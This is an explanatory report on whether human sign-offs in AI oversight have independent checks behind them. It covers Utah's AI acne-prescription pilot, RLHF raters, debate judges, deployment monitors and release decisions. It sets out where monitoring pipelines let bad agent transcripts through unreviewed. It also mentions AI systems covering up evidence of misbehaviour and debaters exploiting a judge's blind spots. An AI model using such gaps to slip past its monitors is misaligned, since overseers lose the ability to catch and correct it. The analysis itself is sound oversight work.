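# Independent Checks Behind Human Sign-Off in AI Oversight

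## What a sign-off is and what counts as an independent check behind it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people inspecting, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. It ranges from paid workers who compare two chatbot answers to committees that decide whether a company may release a new model. Most oversight ends with a person reviewing something and approving it. People sometimes approve things they should have stopped because they are tired, lack expertise or face an error that looks right. The damage then depends on whether a safeguard behind the approval can still catch the error, and whether that safeguard tends to fail on the same cases as the person.

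A *sign-off* is the decision after which an output, a label, an action or a release goes ahead unless someone later steps in. The *final reviewer* is the person who gives it. A *miss* is a bad case that a reviewer approves. A *downstream check* is any review or signal that comes after the sign-off and can still prevent, reverse or limit the harm. For example, a newspaper editor gives a sign-off by passing a story for print. If the story is libellous, it is a miss. A reader's complaint that leads to a correction is a downstream check, but a sub-editor's earlier reading of the story is not, because it came before the sign-off.

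The idea of having a second person check a decision is much older than AI. Armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons so that nobody can act alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed copy. They must then turn their keys at the same moment, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks use a milder version called maker-checker control, in which one employee enters a payment and another confirms it. Both controls work well against a single thief or rogue officer. They do less against a mistake that both people would make. The missile officers check the order against the same code, so neither would catch a mistaken order with a valid code. Both controls also act before the launch or payment and provide for nothing afterwards.

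### The human decision in four oversight schemes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots, human raters compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The rater's pick is the sign-off, and it takes effect when it enters the training data.

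In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who may know too little to settle the question alone. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once the opposing system points it out, even if the judge would not have found it. The judge's verdict is the sign-off, and training rewards the system that wins.

A deployment monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads what an AI system does while people are using it and flags anything suspicious. A human reviewer then looks at the flagged transcript and either clears it, which is the sign-off, or acts on it. Whatever the monitor does not flag goes ahead without a human decision.

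A red team attacks a system to find ways of making it do harm, usually before release and increasingly with AI tools. Its findings go to a manager or committee, whose decision to release the system is the sign-off.

### Four tests for counting a check

Written accounts of oversight tend to be thin on exactly the details a count needs. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that the literature calls for human oversight while leaving out who reviews, what the reviewer gets to see and whether the reviewer may overrule the system. Four tests fill that gap for checks behind a sign-off:

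1. *Timing.* The check comes after the sign-off, and early enough to matter.
2. *Approved cases.* The check covers cases that the reviewer approved, as well as any that the reviewer escalated.
3. *Own evidence.* The checker judges from evidence of their own, without the reviewer's answer.
4. *Power to reverse.* The checker, or someone the checker alerts, can reverse the result.

A scheme's *count on paper* is the number of downstream checks in its own documents that pass all four tests. If the documents don't establish that a check passes a test, the check isn't counted. The count covers only what the scheme commits its operators to do, and careful staff may well do more than that.

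The timing test rules out filters placed in front of the reviewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are bad. A filter blocks 40 of them, the reviewer rejects eight of the remaining ten, and two go through. The scheme would be far worse without the filter, but the filter has already passed the two requests that the reviewer missed and won't check them again.

The same test explains why three people who jointly make one decision give one sign-off. A committee that reads a single dossier, discusses it and votes may well decide better than any member would alone, but it still produces one approval, and nobody is left to notice if that approval is wrong. Having the three review in sequence, each with a veto, doesn't help, because the last is then the final reviewer and the other two reviewed earlier.

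The approved-cases test matters most for escalation. In many organisations, junior reviewers send difficult cases to a senior reviewer, who looks like a second layer on an organisation chart but never sees the cases where one would be most useful. Those cases are the misses, which the junior reviewer approved, typically without enough doubt to escalate them.

The own-evidence test is harder to satisfy than it looks. A checker who reads the first answer before forming a view may go along with it. Researchers have studied this effect among nurses who double-check drug doses. Hiding the answer is difficult when the checker receives only approved cases, because the checker can infer the verdict. An organisation can avoid this by mixing in rejected cases or cases with planted errors, and by having the checker record a judgement from the raw material before opening the reviewer's notes.

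The checker does not need the power to reverse the decision. An auditor who can only write to a regulator still counts as an independent check if the regulator can act in time, but a log that nobody has a duty to read does not.

A sampled audit can pass all four tests and still miss most cases, so it should be weighted by its *coverage*, the share of approved cases it examines. An auditor who examines a random 10% of cases and recognises 80% of the errors in them will catch about 8% of all errors. Sampling is better at finding faults that repeat. A single bad case has a 10% chance of being sampled, but a fault that occurs in ten cases has about a 65% chance of appearing in the sample at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A sampled audit can therefore reveal a recurring fault, but only after it has harmed some people. The count of independent checks should list this audit as one check with 10% coverage.

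### Organisational and statistical independence

According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, defines technical, managerial and financial independence and reserves the term "independent verification" for an organisation that has all three. Roughly, the verifiers form their own understanding of the problem, answer to different managers from the developers, and have a budget that the developers don't control.

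All of this concerns who the checkers are and who directs and pays them, but statistical independence depends on which cases they get wrong. From here on, an *independent check* is one that is no more likely to miss a bad case when the final reviewer has missed it.

Ghanem's case of two separate organisations that license the same AI model shows the gap between the two kinds of independence most clearly. In an invented example, one firm writes payment software and uses the model to help its engineers approve each change. Out of 1,000 flaws, they miss 100. A bank hires a second firm, which shares no staff, managers or money with the first, to review the approved code. The second firm ordinarily misses 10% of flaws, so if the two firms' misses were unrelated, about ten flaws would survive both reviews. But the second firm also relies on the model, and if the model does not recognise the kind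 of flaw that the first firm missed, the second firm may miss nearly all 100 again. Its *conditional miss rate*, the share of the final reviewer's misses that the next check also misses, would then be close to 100%, even though the arrangement fully satisfies the standard.

Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of AI-written programs and between models that judge other models, but nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and test the same software all fail together. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that they do. Even without that measurement, we cannot infer from separate ownership which flaws two reviewers will overlook.

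Two checkers may also lack organisational independence and still overlook quite different flaws, as when two colleagues at adjacent desks check the same code, one by reading it and the other by running an analyser that applies fixed rules. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of roles, to be measured on that pair, and grants that fixed-rule tools or differently built models can supply it for the kinds of fault they cover. Organisational independence protects the power to reverse, since a checker whose manager wants the product released may find a flaw and still be overruled.

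None of the four tests measures a conditional miss rate. The own-evidence test rules out shared errors caused by seeing the earlier answer, but not those with other causes, such as common training or a common data source. The count on paper is therefore the most independent checks a scheme can document, and the actual number may be lower.

### The count for Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence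 Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the stages, and the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) adds the patient numbers. In stage one, which covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently review every prescription and must both approve it before it goes out. In stage two, which lasts at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage covers up to 500 patients by the company's account, or roughly the next 500 according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In stage three, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at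 least 10%, plus every case with a reported side effect.

Stage one looks like the two-person rule and is counted the same way. The prescription waits for both physicians, so their joint approval is the sign-off and neither counts as a check behind the other. Automatic blocks on minors, pregnant patients and severe cases come before the sign-off. A pharmacist may come after it, and the office requires companies in its prescribing pilots to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. But the pharmacist receives the approved prescription, which is the reviewers' answer, and nothing in the office's description indicates that the pharmacist also receives the face scan.

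From stage two on, no person signs off the individual prescription, and the AI system takes the final reviewer's place. The weekly physician review comes after the prescription, covers every case and can lead to a change of treatment. A week's wait is probably acceptable for a mild skin cream but would be too long for a drug that can injure in a day. It is unclear whether the review is independent, because neither the office's page nor the company's account indicates whether the physician forms a view from the scan before seeing what the AI prescribed. The agreement incorporates a detailed safety protocol, and if that protocol requires physicians to judge first, the weekly review would count as an independent check. In stage three the same uncertainty remains, the wait grows to as much as a month, and the review covers only about 10% of cases, so even if physicians judge first, it would count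 as one check on that 10%.

One check, the reaction of the patient's own skin, does qualify as independent at every stage. Irritation appears whether or not anyone expected it, usually early enough to stop the cream. Patients can consult a physician free of charge at any hour, and KSL reports that the company checks in weekly and moves patients who are not improving to a clinician. Coverage depends on how many patients respond, and a wrong diagnosis that causes no visible trouble will be missed.

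| Check | Timing | Approved cases | Own evidence | Power to reverse | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one: second physician | No, acts before issue | All | Same scan and AI prescription as the first | Can block | 0 |
| Stage two: weekly physician review | Yes, for mild creams | All | Not stated publicly by the office or company | Yes | 0 |
| Stage three: monthly physician sample | Up to a month late | At least 10% | Not stated publicly by the office or company | Yes | 0 |
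| All stages: patient reports and check-ins | Yes, for harm that shows early | Patients who respond | Yes | Yes, through a clinician | 1 |

The count is the same in all three stages, but the stages are not equally safe. In stage one, a bad prescription gets out only if two physicians both miss it, while in stage three physicians never see most prescriptions. The count doesn't measure the quality of the sign-off itself, and a strong sign-off can be worth more than a weak check behind it. Even so, two physicians can miss the same problem for the same reason. If the questionnaire is the only source of information about pregnancy, a patient who answers that question wrongly will get past the automatic block, the AI and both physicians, because they all rely on that answer.

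The pilot also requires a larger sign-off, the state's written approval to move from one stage to the next. To get it, the company must show 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians and no serious adverse events. Agreement is weak evidence if the physicians see the AI's prescription before they judge, because a physician who defers to a wrong prescription raises the agreement rate. The number of prescriptions can also mislead. In a separate pilot, where an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, the office originally let the system advance after 250 prescriptions in total but now requires 250 in each group of medicines.

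The state's approval is backed by a rule that does pass the four tests, at least for later patients. The company must report any severe adverse event to regulators within 24 hours, and the report pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review. An injury is evidence independent of what officials believed when they approved the stage, but the rule works only if the company learns of the injury and reports it. Outside auditors also examine decision logs and stress-test the system's safeguards. Because they work from de-identified records, they cannot call back a particular patient's prescription, but the office can end the pilot at any time based on their findings.

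## Who checks the human rater and the debate judge in published training designs

A mistaken sign-off during training affects more people and is harder to trace than a bad prescription in Utah's acne pilot, which affects one patient, whose skin may reveal the mistake. When a rater picks the worse of two chatbot answers, that choice becomes part of the data that shapes the model, and the people who later receive bad answers never see it. The papers that proposed RLHF and debate describe their procedures in enough detail to apply the four tests to each step.

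### The path of one preference label

Modern RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari game players. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip, on average within three to five seconds. A neural network called the reward predictor learned from their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

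Suppose a customer asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. In this pipeline, the model drafts four to nine answers, and one of about 40 contractors ranks them. The contractor mistakenly ranks a fluent answer with the wrong dose above a clumsy answer with the right one.

A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 pairs. The *reward model*, a smaller version of GPT-3 altered to output a single score, trains on these pairs by minimising the average of

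−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that a rater would prefer the first answer, and a gap of about 1.4 means an 80% chance. Training therefore pushes the score of the fluent wrong answer above the score of the correct one.

The chatbot then trains on about 31,000 more prompts that no rater has labelled, and only the reward model scores its answers. No person reviews the painkiller ranking again.

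### Why the reward model is not a check on its labels

The reward model fails the own-evidence test because it learned which answers people prefer from the raters' labels. It looks like a second reviewer because it acts after the rater, scores every answer the chatbot produces in training, and determines what the chatbot learns through those scores. But if raters regularly prefer fluent answers with wrong doses, the reward model that best fits their labels scores such answers highest. The more accurately a reward model predicts the labels, the more of the raters' shared misses it repeats, so its conditional miss rate on them approaches 100%.

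Testing a reward model on labels from new raters can't reveal a mistake that all the raters make, because the test treats the new labels as correct. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained the reward model on labels from four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training set. The small drop is good evidence that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of particular raters, but all five groups could still have shared the same mistake.

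### Agreement rates, test questions and evaluations

To limit costs, most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller each. When raters judged the same comparisons, they agreed 72.6% of the time. A second rater who judges the answers afresh has their own evidence, but Ouyang and colleagues used the agreement rate to describe the team and report no step for correcting labels when raters disagreed.

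Some projects let several raters vote. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting improves the label, but the vote is then the sign-off, and nobody checks it independently.

Test questions with known answers mostly check the rater. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test before hiring them, so the test could not catch bad labels they produced later. Other projects mix known-answer questions into the daily work, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes as a standard tool, and then retrain raters or discard poor data. This can undo a careless rater's earlier work by removing those labels. It is much less effective against a careful rater who is wrong about a subject such as painkillers, because the planted questions only cover what somebody already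 knew how to answer. Many preference questions have no correct answer, so they cannot be used as tests.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits for raters whose standards drift. An audit could pass all four tests if the auditor re-rated a random sample of labeled items without seeing the accepted labels and had the authority to correct those labels. Neither of the two founding RLHF papers describes such an audit.

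Evaluations of the finished model come closer to an independent check. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The new raters came from the same contracting firms, so they may share the original raters' blind spots. The team also ran public benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true. A benchmark with its own reference answers does not depend on the raters' judgment, and a bad result can lead developers to change the model. When RLHF lowered scores on several public datasets, the team mixed ordinary training text back into the process and recovered much of the loss.

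That fault came from the training method, however, not from a bad label. The team set no minimum score that would lead them to review the labels or withhold the model if it fell short. For example, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and the team reported this without linking any correction to it. A benchmark also covers only the questions it contains, so the wrong painkiller dose would probably never come up.

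Further labelling is another possible check. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their agents trained. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Later comparisons can correct such behaviour. But the system ran several reward predictors side by side and mostly sent people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed. If all the raters make the same mistake, every predictor learns it, so the predictors agree and the case is unlikely to reach a person again. Escalation to senior staff has the same weakness.

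Users could supply independent evidence because someone who follows bad advice may suffer the result, as when an acne patient's skin gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues drew prompts from customers but describe no way for a customer's complaint to correct a label. *Users as Annotators* proposes collecting preferences from ordinary users, which produces more labels, but each preference is another sign-off rather than evidence of how the advice turned out.

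### AI feedback in place of the rater

Developers may well check labels more thoroughly now than they did for InstructGPT in 2022, but published reports make this hard to establish. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes wide differences in how current pipelines select, instruct and validate their raters, and finds that technical reports often explain these choices only in part or not at all. One common check is to compare raters' labels with "gold" labels written by the system's designers. The designers usually write the raters' instructions too, so a mistake in their thinking can affect both sets of labels.

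Developers also replace or supplement raters with AI feedback. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a method in which people write a "constitution", a set of principles for good behaviour, and an AI evaluator applies it to another model's answers. The evaluator's judgement becomes the sign-off, and the people who wrote the constitution don't review individual judgements. The method can work even when the evaluator and the model in training started out as the same model. But this recreates the problem of Ghanem's two firms that license one AI model, because the evaluator may not recognise the kinds of error that the model in training makes.

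AI feedback could check the human rater if the AI evaluator judged each pair without seeing the human label and another person settled any disagreement. If the AI replaces the rater instead, each label still depends on a single sign-off.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a design that revisits some approved cases. An AI auditor screens each answer, and a judge, who may be human, reviews every answer the auditor flags. The judge also reviews a random share of the answers the auditor passes, so the auditor can't hide errors by never raising a flag. If the judge doesn't know whether the auditor flagged an answer, this is in principle an independent check, with coverage equal to the random share. But it checks only the auditor. No later reviewer examines the judge's verdict, and the training target is value as the judge measures it, which the paper distinguishes from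 true correctness.

### What comes after the verdict in debate

Debate includes a second party whose job is solely to find mistakes. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements before the judge names the winner.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate a choice of holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact whose absence might have led to a wrong verdict. But the rebuttals all come before the verdict, so they fail the timing test for the same reason as a filter placed in front of a reviewer. Suppose Bob is wrong about the expedited service, but Alice fails to correct him and the judge believes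 him. Bob then wins and training rewards him, and Alice has no further turn in which to correct the error.

Irving and colleagues mention two arrangements that resemble a review of the judge's verdict. Because human time is limited, a model trained on human verdicts would judge most debates, and developers could show the same debate to the model and to a person to see how well their verdicts match. This tests whether the model copies the person, and the person's verdict is again assumed to be correct. They also suggest a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, which would still be one joint sign-off.

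Their argument for debate requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, and that judges be good enough to follow the refutation. In theory, a judge who can reliably check only simple steps could settle very complex questions by watching two perfect debaters. The authors infer that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people reach it. They worry most about *belief bias*, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion already seems true.

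#### Prover-estimator debate

Later protocols improve the contest between the debaters but don't change the judge's position. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a trick in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false part. For example, the debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding the range that contains a factor could take an infeasible amount of computing.

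In prover-estimator debate, a *prover* splits a claim into subclaims and an *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. The estimator can respond to obfuscation by expressing doubt, without having to locate the flaw.

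The human's answer determines the final reward and ends the protocol. Suppose the estimator gave the final subclaim a probability of 0.3 and the prover called that too low. If the human judges the subclaim true, the prover gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the estimator loses the same amount. If the human wrongly judges it false, the prover loses 0.3 and the estimator gains it. The possible reward grows from round to round so that an honest prover can recover earlier losses when the estimator is finally scored against the human's judgement. The last round therefore has the largest possible gains and losses, and it is also where a human error does the most damage.

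Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source whose answers are correct by definition, and define a correct conclusion as whatever follows from those answers. If people always misjudge a certain kind of subclaim, the theorem still holds, but the debaters learn the wrong conclusion. The proof also requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims barely affect the conclusion. This requirement is sensible when human judgements are fuzzy, but it doesn't include any review of them. They leave systematic human error to future work.

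The successor protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is simpler and offers worst-case guarantees for the same class of problems. It still relies on human judgements to verify the debate.

#### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Most of the authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. They state that current techniques can't support the argument. They treat judge error more thoroughly than the other debate papers do.

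In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a model simulates the human judge. The developer must show that human judgement has limited systematic error and, separately, that the simulation does too when compared with the humans. Replacing the person could matter a good deal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws the finding in its title from experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where developers can compare verdicts with known answers. They would test the judge on these cases before the verdicts that matter, but warn that good results may not carry over to questions without known answers.

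In the sketch, the agent's answers and actions continue to go through debate while it is in use, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for rarely treating safety as something to maintain throughout a system's life. The retraining partly addresses this criticism, but it uses the same reward as the original training, so a flaw in the judge persists.

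The developer also trains a "checker" version of the model to debate each of the agent's finished research papers several times, and uses a paper only if every debate finds it true. This step comes after the training verdicts, covers approved work and can block it. If the judge missed a false paper 20% of the time at random, five debates would all miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But the sketch names no separate judge for these debates, and if the simulated judge has a fixed blind spot, all five will pass a false paper that falls within it. The repeated debates fail the own-evidence test because they consult the same judge again, and in any case their unanimous result is the sign-off on the paper.

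Irving's follow-up post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), proposes something closer to a real check. The debater attacking a claim could overrule the human's answers on a small fraction ε of questions, and the claim would succeed only if its supporting argument held up despite any errors within that fraction. The attacker picks the questions with a rule fixed in advance, so if a scheme adopted the proposal, it might count as one check on at most that fraction of answers, though a crude one, because the attacker could also overrule correct answers.

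Irving also points out that even if people are wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, trained debaters may steer towards odd questions that people mostly get wrong.

### Do single errors wash out?

The best defence of these designs is that they don't depend on any one decision. A chatbot learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so an occasional mistake has little effect. Buhl and colleagues expect random judge errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance in their reward predictor by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers would be right by chance, so the assumed error rate is 5% even on the easiest comparisons.

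The defence is correct for random errors. Suppose the training data covers 10,000 kinds of question, and the reward model effectively takes a majority vote among the labels for each kind. In one case, each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the other, raters are always right except on 5% of the kinds, where they all share a bias.

| Labels for each kind of question | Wrong majorities with 20% random error | Wrong majorities with a shared 5% bias |
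|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 579 | 500 |
| 25 | 4 | 500 |

Random error starts out four times as harmful as the shared bias but almost disappears as the developer buys more labels, while the shared bias stays at 500. With 20% random error, raters still choose the better answer 80% of the time, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher, though by a smaller margin. Under the shared bias, it learns to score the worse answer higher.

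Averaging requires separate judgements. When one person ranks nine answers, the ranking yields 36 pairwise comparisons that all reflect that person's view. Ouyang and colleagues found that treating these comparisons as unrelated data made the reward model overfit.

The three-way vote on summaries gives the defence some support. If three raters each matched a perfect reference 72% of the time and made unrelated errors, their majority would match it 81% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, but the reference was far from perfect, since the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. With a reference that imperfect, and if every comparison were equally hard, unrelated errors would give about 78%, so the raters' mistakes behaved much like unrelated ones. Mistakes that the raters and the researchers shared would not show up in either figure.

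Judgements about values look less random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that raters' inconsistencies were biased in particular directions. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Unbiased noise should mostly have cancelled out, so the reversals suggest bias, though they don't establish which verdicts were right.

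A bias shared by InstructGPT's raters probably reached the finished model. The team told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The model then hedged on easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, and the team suspected the instruction was the cause. Raters who follow the same instruction will agree with one another, so measuring their agreement or collecting more of their labels would not reveal the problem.

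Training can also make a shared bias worse, because it selects for whatever scores well. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's possible answers have a flaw that raters find attractive, and the reward model scores these above all others. If the chatbot drafts 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a flawed answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

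In a small 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters found a judge's weak spots even as they made it more accurate. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were fairly scattered. When two debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because a 5 could easily pass for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed the clustering to a rule that let debaters reveal only non-blank pixels.

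Developers can limit the damage from bad labels and verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues penalised the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits how far it can exploit a bad score. Buhl and colleagues confine their argument to settings where a few errors do little harm. Neither these measures nor averaging identifies which labels or verdicts are wrong.

### The counts for raters and judges

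None of the RLHF or debate designs has an independent check on the human rater or judge. The table lists the later steps that come closest, along with the rebuttal in debate, which is easy to mistake for a check on the verdict.

| Scheme and sign-off | Possible check | Timing | Approved cases | Own evidence | Power to reverse | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for robots and games (Christiano and colleagues): rater's choice of clip | Further comparisons during training | Yes | No, favours doubtful pairs | Yes | Yes, by retraining | 0 |
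| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues): rater's ranking | Reward model | Yes | All | No, learned from the labels | Yes | 0 |
| InstructGPT: rater's ranking | Agreement between raters | Yes | Shared comparisons only | Yes | None described | 0 |
| InstructGPT: rater's ranking | New raters and benchmarks | Yes | Model's answers to test prompts, not the labels | Yes | No rule for acting on results | 0 |
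| InstructGPT: rater's ranking | User complaints | No route described | – | – | – | 0 |
| AI feedback (Dung and Mai): AI evaluator's judgement | None described | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Audited training (*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*): auditor lets an answer through | Judge's random review | Yes | Random share | Only if the judge doesn't know about the flag | Yes | 1 on that share if so, otherwise 0 |
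| Debate (Irving and colleagues): judge's verdict | Opponent's rebuttal | No, before the verdict | All | Yes | Only by persuading the judge | 0 |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues): human answer in the last round | None described | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Debate safety case (Buhl and colleagues): simulated judge's verdict | Trial debates | No, before use | No, other cases | Yes, where answers are known | Not for individual verdicts | 0 |
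| Debate safety case: simulated judge's verdict | Repeated debates on finished papers | Yes | All papers | No, same judge | Yes | 0 |

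## Who checks the monitor, the red team and the release decision in published deployment plans

After training a model, a developer decides whether its staff may use it and, later, whether the public may. It also monitors what the model does in both settings. At this stage, someone who looks in the right place can still find a fault introduced earlier by a bad label or a wrong verdict. During 2026, companies and governments published much more about who does this checking, including the terms on which outside evaluators now work in the companies' offices.

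### How a flag reaches a person

AI companies now use tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for internal research and engineering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies review that work. An AI monitor reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags anything potentially harmful. Other AI systems filter the flags and summarise those that remain. A person then reads a selection covering less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

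A bad transcript can get through if the monitor doesn't flag it, the filter drops the flag, or the person reads it and clears it. Only the last of these is a human sign-off. In the other two cases, an AI system has taken the final reviewer's place, as in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot.

Anyone designing a second check needs to know where most of the misses are. In an invented week, agents produce ten million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The monitor flags 10,000 transcripts, including 80 of the bad ones. The filter keeps 200, including 60 bad ones, and the human reviewer recognises 54 of those. That leaves 46 bad transcripts that get through:

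| Where the bad transcript escaped | Bad transcripts | Pool a later check would have to search |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised no flag | 20 | 9,990,000 |
| Filter dropped the flag | 20 | 9,800 |
| Reviewer cleared it | 6 | 146 |

A second person who rereads whatever the first one cleared could catch at most six of the 46. They might catch fewer if both people read the AI's summary instead of the transcript, because neither would see a harmful step that the summary omitted. To pass the own-evidence test, the second reader would have to start from the raw transcript without knowing the first reader's verdict.

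### Second looks at unflagged activity

In a random audit, people read a sample of transcripts whether or not the monitor flagged them. Such an audit can pass all four tests, but how much it finds depends heavily on where the sample comes from. In the invented week, an auditor who reads 490 of the 9,800 dismissed flags will find one bad transcript on average. An auditor who reads the same number of unflagged transcripts each week will find a bad one about once in 20 years. A company with few human readers would benefit from assigning most of them to dismissed flags, although reading those flags won't reveal the kinds of harm its monitor doesn't recognise.

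Retrospective scans, in which the company runs a newer monitor over stored transcripts, can cover far more. They may catch an agent that has misbehaved quietly for weeks in time, though they are too late to stop one that does its damage in minutes. If the company trained the newer monitor on the old one's verdicts, the scan will repeat the old monitor's misses, much as a reward model repeats those of its raters. A scan also needs complete records. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, warned about AI systems that cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure.

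User reports provide evidence from outside the company. A user can notice that an agent has deleted their files even if the monitor missed it. But an agent that does research inside the company has no customers to report problems, and users who asked for harmful help and got it have no reason to report it.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find ways a system could fail. Their reports can improve a monitor but may not identify anything it has already let through. Outsiders also can't test systems they can't access, which rules out most internal monitoring.

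METR has tested such internal systems with the companies' permission. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They measure how good the monitor is, much as labelling projects measure raters by planting known-answer questions among their tasks. The company can then repair the monitor, but nobody rechecks the activity that the monitor approved.

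An assessment that METR plans at OpenAI comes much closer to being an independent check on the monitor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the plan. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities, sample transcripts and saved versions of the model, and run its own experiments. This would give it its own evidence about cases that the monitor passed. The description commits OpenAI to providing access but not to any particular step if METR finds something, so METR would have no stated power to reverse OpenAI's decisions.

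### Who signs off on a release

People still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list the decision-makers as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers who run a company's safety policy, and safety and security committees. They expect that companies may soon delegate some of these decisions to AI agents. If so, the question of who double-checks would apply to releases, as it already does to monitoring.

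Red teams and outside evaluators supply these people with evidence. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Outside groups examined GPT-5's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, among other things. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

All of this testing comes before the sign-off, so it fails the timing test for the same reason as a filter placed before a reviewer. It may be the most useful scrutiny a model gets, since problems found before release don't harm customers. But the red team has no further role if the committee reads its findings and releases the model anyway.

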